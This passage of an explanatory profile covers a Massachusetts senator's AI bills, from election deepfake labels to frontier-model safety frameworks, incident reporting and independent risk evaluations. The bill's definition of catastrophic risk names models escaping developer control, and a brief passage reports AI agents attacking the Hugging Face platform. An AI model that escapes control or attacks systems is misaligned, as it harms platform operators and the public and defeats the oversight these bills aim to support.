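The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes in election communications* (2024) would have restricted deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. Nobody could distribute one that they knew, or should have known, was meant to deceive voters or damage a candidate or party, unless it carried a label saying that AI had generated or manipulated it. A video had to show the label throughout, in type as large as any other text on the screen. Candidates could sue and collect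 up to $10,000 per incident, which some press coverage called a fine. The bill exempted satire and, under certain conditions, news organisations.

In his *S.2730 Written Testimony*, Finegold compared the label to the notices that already tell voters who paid for a campaign advertisement. He also repeated his argument that legislators had "missed the boat" on social media.

At the hearing on May 7, even the technology industry supported labels. Chris Gilrein of TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, asked for two changes, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *lawmakers hear testimony on bill banning political deepfakes*. He wanted companies to be free to share deepfakes to detect fraud, and whoever made or sponsored the message to be responsible for labeling them, not the platform that carried it. Craig Holman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the bill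 "very respectful of First Amendment rights" because it required disclosure rather than banning anything outright.

The House had already approved a different measure in its budget. It would have required a label on any paid political advertisement containing AI-generated audio or video, deceptive or not, with a $1,000 fine for each violation. The measure would have been easier to enforce, since nobody would have had to prove an intent to deceive, but it would not have covered a fake posted by someone with no link to a campaign.

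The election committee sent Finegold's bill to the technology committee, which replaced it in June with *An Act relative to disinformation in elections* (2024). The new draft also covered false recordings about how an election was being run, and it let the attorney general ask a court to stop a fake from spreading. It partly addressed Gilrein's concern by stating that it did not alter Section 230, the federal law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

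But it also made cases harder to win. A candidate would have to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence and show "actual malice", which in American free-speech law means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. These requirements probably gave the bill a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge, but they would have been a serious obstacle for a candidate with a few days left before an election. The draft did not become law, and Moore filed a version of it the following January.

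### The 2024 economic development law

Finegold had more success with spending. His committee questioned the governor's economic development secretary in March 2023 and received a briefing on the administration's economic plan that December, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's hearing schedule. The Senate president also appointed him to the council that advises the governor on the plan, according to WHAV's *Spilka Reappoints Sen. Finegold to Statewide Economic Development Planning Council*.

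Governor Maura Healey turned the plan into a borrowing bill, and Finegold was the Senate's lead negotiator on the conference committee. Healey signed the bill, the Mass Leads Act, in November 2024. It authorised nearly $4 billion, including $100 million for a state AI hub to help businesses, universities and public bodies use the technology. Healey proposed the AI money, so Finegold's contribution was helping to get it through the legislature.

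## What has he proposed for the most powerful AI models, and why?

Finegold wants the companies that build the most powerful AI models to plan for disasters, publish their plans and accept outside checks. His first bill on the subject, in January 2025, would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The version the Senate passed in July 2026 contains no such ban, but it would make Massachusetts the first state to require regular outside tests of how dangerous the models are. Another senator added the testing rule through an amendment. The House has not agreed to any part of the bill.

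### Who and what the rules cover

The 2026 Senate text depends on three terms.

A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and has annual revenue of more than $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The revenue test exempts start-ups and universities.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or to at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault,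 extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not cover job losses or election deepfakes, however widespread they become.

An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models for catastrophic risk. It must not depend on the developer financially or answer to its management.

### The January 2025 bill

Finegold filed S.37 on January 17, 2025, two months after Healey signed the Mass Leads Act. The first part created a state fund to support AI companies, research and entrepreneurship programmes, though the bill itself put no money in it. The rest imposed safety duties on anyone training a model above the same computing threshold at a cost of more than $100 million. Under the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), a developer would have had to:

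- Build in a way to shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol, before training began.
- Test before release whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- Keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- Hire an outside investigator every year to check that the company was complying, and publish a redacted report.
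- Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train such a model. Finegold calls the shutdown requirement a "killswitch" in his summary on the Massachusetts Legislature's page for *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 5% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 15% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, those limits would have been $5 million and $15 million.

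The release ban was the bill's most demanding and vaguest part. S.37 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as the quality of its safety protocol, but it did not define an unreasonable risk. A company might have learned that it had misjudged the risk only when the attorney general sued.

Much of S.37 came from SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The shared provisions include the thresholds, the shutdown requirement and the checks on computing customers. Finegold reportedly coordinated with Wiener. The similarities make that plausible but don't prove it, since Finegold could have drawn on the published bill without working with Wiener.

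### The October 2025 new draft

S.37 went to Moore's technology committee, which held a hearing on September 11, 2025, on the bill, social media algorithms, and AI in health care decisions, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. In October, the committee reported a new draft, S.2630.

By then Newsom had signed a milder Wiener bill, SB 53, and the committee largely copied it. The new draft used the California law's name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and some of its drafting conventions, such as "subdivisions" where S.37 had "subsections".

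The Massachusetts Senate text of S.2630 kept Finegold's innovation fund but dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the annual investigation and the customer checks. Large frontier developers would instead have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the attorney general, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives were in immediate danger. The draft would also set up a 14-member group to plan MassCompute, a public computing cluster.

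S.37 would have allowed the state to argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release. S.2630 would instead leave that judgement to each company, though the state could penalise companies that misled the public or broke their own rules.

### The 2026 economic development bill

In June, the joint committee that Finegold co-chairs added frontier AI rules to Healey's 2026 economic development bill, which had none. The committee's version brought back an annual outside audit. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, wrote to Finegold and his House counterpart, Carole Fiola, to oppose it.

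The House left the rules out of its bill. A member proposed restoring them in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, and CCIA and SIIA objected again in almost the same words. The House passed the bill 148 to 2 on July 8 without any frontier AI provisions.

The Senate Ways and Means Committee restored the act on July 16, without the audit. The committee's version was stricter than S.2630 in several ways. It raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and required companies to report the theft of a model even if nobody had been hurt. It also required companies' frameworks to address the possibility of AI systems automating AI research.

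During the floor debate, Senator Michael Rush offered amendment 471, and the Senate adopted it. The amendment, whose text appears in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), restored the annual audit and added requirements for published risk reports and independent evaluations. It also fixed the whistleblower section, which had protected "covered employees" without defining the term.

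| | S.37, January 2025 | S.2630, October 2025 | Ways and Means text, July 2026 | With amendment 471, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Required outside review | Annual compliance investigation | None | None | Annual compliance audit, and a risk evaluation at least every 120 days |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
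| Maximum civil penalty | 5% of training computing cost, then 15% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Other amendments to the same bill dealt with AI-generated sexual images of children and with armed robots, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

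### How the evaluations would work

1. The developer publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its released models, and of any internal model that is materially more capable than those. It updates the report at least every 180 days.
2. It hires an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report, and in any case has an evaluation done at least every 120 days, or about three times a year. The developer can choose the evaluator and pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The evaluator must tell the attorney general who funds it and what other work it has done for the company.
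3. The company gives the evaluator access to its most capable models and to unredacted documents, and answers its questions. It may require the evaluator to work on its premises and restrict copying.
4. The evaluator makes its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk. It also reviews the company's latest risk report and states whether it disagrees.
5. The evaluator publishes its findings within 30 days of delivering them to the company. Redactions are allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

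The state could not use the findings to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). A company could receive an alarming evaluation and release the model anyway. The attorney general could sue if the company had made misleading statements or broken its own framework, but the maximum penalty of $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Amendment 471 also did not change the penalty clause, which doesn't clearly cover a company that never hires an evaluator. The rule would therefore have to work mainly through publicity.

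Illinois already requires an outside audit, but only once a year, and the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the legally required disclosures. A company with a weak safety plan could therefore pass by following it. Massachusetts would have a similar annual audit. The evaluations are meant to cover what that audit misses, because the evaluator would judge the model's danger independently of the company's guidelines.

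It isn't clear that enough qualified evaluators exist. CCIA and SIIA argued in July that there was no credible or standardised system even for the simpler annual audits, and that Massachusetts should study the question first, as Virginia had decided to do. Amendment 471 partly addresses this by requiring the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing and help new organisations get started. But that plan is due a year after the act takes effect, and evaluations could begin as early as January 1, 2027, so the first evaluations would probably come before the standards. The associations also complained that small businesses and start-ups would bear the heaviest burden, but this objection is much weaker because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

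### Which provisions are Finegold's

Finegold introduced the subject with S.37, but most of the wording of the transparency act came from California by way of Moore's committee. Finegold's own committee then put the act into the economic development bill, and as the bill's manager he helped get it through the Senate. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) therefore gives him too much credit by describing him as the sponsor of the AI provisions.

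The annual audit can more fairly be credited to Finegold, since S.37 included a yearly outside investigation and his committee's June version also had an audit. The risk reports and the 120-day evaluations are formally Rush's proposals. But the name on an amendment does not show who wrote it, as with Finegold's hydrogen amendment in 2007, and Finegold may well have contributed to this one. He has defended outside checks in public since then.

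### His case for acting now

Finegold would prefer Congress to regulate AI. At an Axios event in Boston on September 29, 2026, he said that states should not be pursuing AI legislation but had to because the federal government was doing nothing. "We will continue to step forward until there's a federal law in place," he said (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

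The Senate text partly reflects this position. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, the attorney general can let companies follow those instead. The text has no similar provision for the evaluations.

He was right that Congress had not passed a law, but in June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On September 1 Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up their legislation, and she called existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026). A law like the June draft could override the Massachusetts rules soon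 after they took effect.

His second argument is that safety rules need not drive away the state's AI industry. "We can have a robust AI economy and have adequate guardrails," he told the Boston audience, repeating a point he had made when the Senate passed the bill. His legislation has consistently combined funding with safety rules. S.37 included an innovation fund, and the 2026 bill authorises $75 million for AI development. This combination doesn't show that companies will stay once they are regulated. However, the rules apply to developers based on their size and models, wherever their offices are, so leaving Massachusetts would not be an obvious way to escape them.

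### The companies' positions

OpenAI mainly objects that frequent evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks legislators fear. Ryan reported that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

The text of amendment 471 gives only limited support to the claim about delay. Evaluations follow a calendar schedule, and companies don't have to wait for one before releasing a model. Evaluations would still take up safety staff's time, and a cautious company might hold a release until the evaluator finished. The comparison with car inspections is also a little awkward for OpenAI, because a car that fails can be taken off the road.

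OpenAI also wants states to follow a common standard based on the Illinois law. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer", Fowler said. "It just means confusion." California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the Massachusetts act would require much the same, and the main difference is its evaluation rule. A company could meet that rule with one set of tests, whatever other states require, so the objection looks stronger when applied to cost than to confusion. The concern about confusion would be stronger if several states adopted different testing rules.

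The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI in the dispute. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* says that report came amid growing concern about rogue AI agents, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Anthropic supports the proposal and has called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Brian Peters, who runs its government affairs in North America, said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" and that government needed the power to step in when an evaluator found a problem. The Senate text provides for an evaluator but gives the government very little power to step in.

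Anthropic sponsored the September event where Finegold spoke, and Peters made his remarks there in the sponsor's segment. The company also sponsored a voter poll in July. Neither the event nor the poll is a neutral measure of opinion on the bill, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that bind its competitors. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, in avoiding those rules.

Finegold has answered his critics in general terms. At the event he noted that some leading AI companies have publicly called for more unified safeguards, but OpenAI could cite the same calls to argue for copying Illinois. According to Moberg's account, he did not address the argument about cybersecurity models.

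### In conference

The Senate passed its version on July 24, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), although the Senate's press release is dated a day earlier. The chambers appointed a conference committee on July 30. Its members are Senators Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant and Representatives Aaron Michlewitz, Fiola and Michael Soter.

Finegold and Fiola chair the committee that first added the AI rules, which should help. But the rules are a small part of a $575 million bill, in which the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026) counts 365 policy sections. The senators may have to trade some of their proposals for others. In 2024, when Finegold was lead negotiator, the final economic development law left out the Senate's plans to allow happy hours and raise the age for juvenile court, according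 to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026). Healey also has to accept the AI rules, which were not in her original proposal. Because the bill authorises spending, she can veto individual sections.

New rules give the negotiators more time than they would have had in earlier years by allowing formal sessions on conference bills after the end of July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). On December 3 the bill was still in talks. According to Mendelsohn, Michlewitz said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while Rodrigues was optimistic. If the two chambers do not pass a common text before the session ends on January 5, 2027, the bill will lapse and Finegold will have to file his proposals again.
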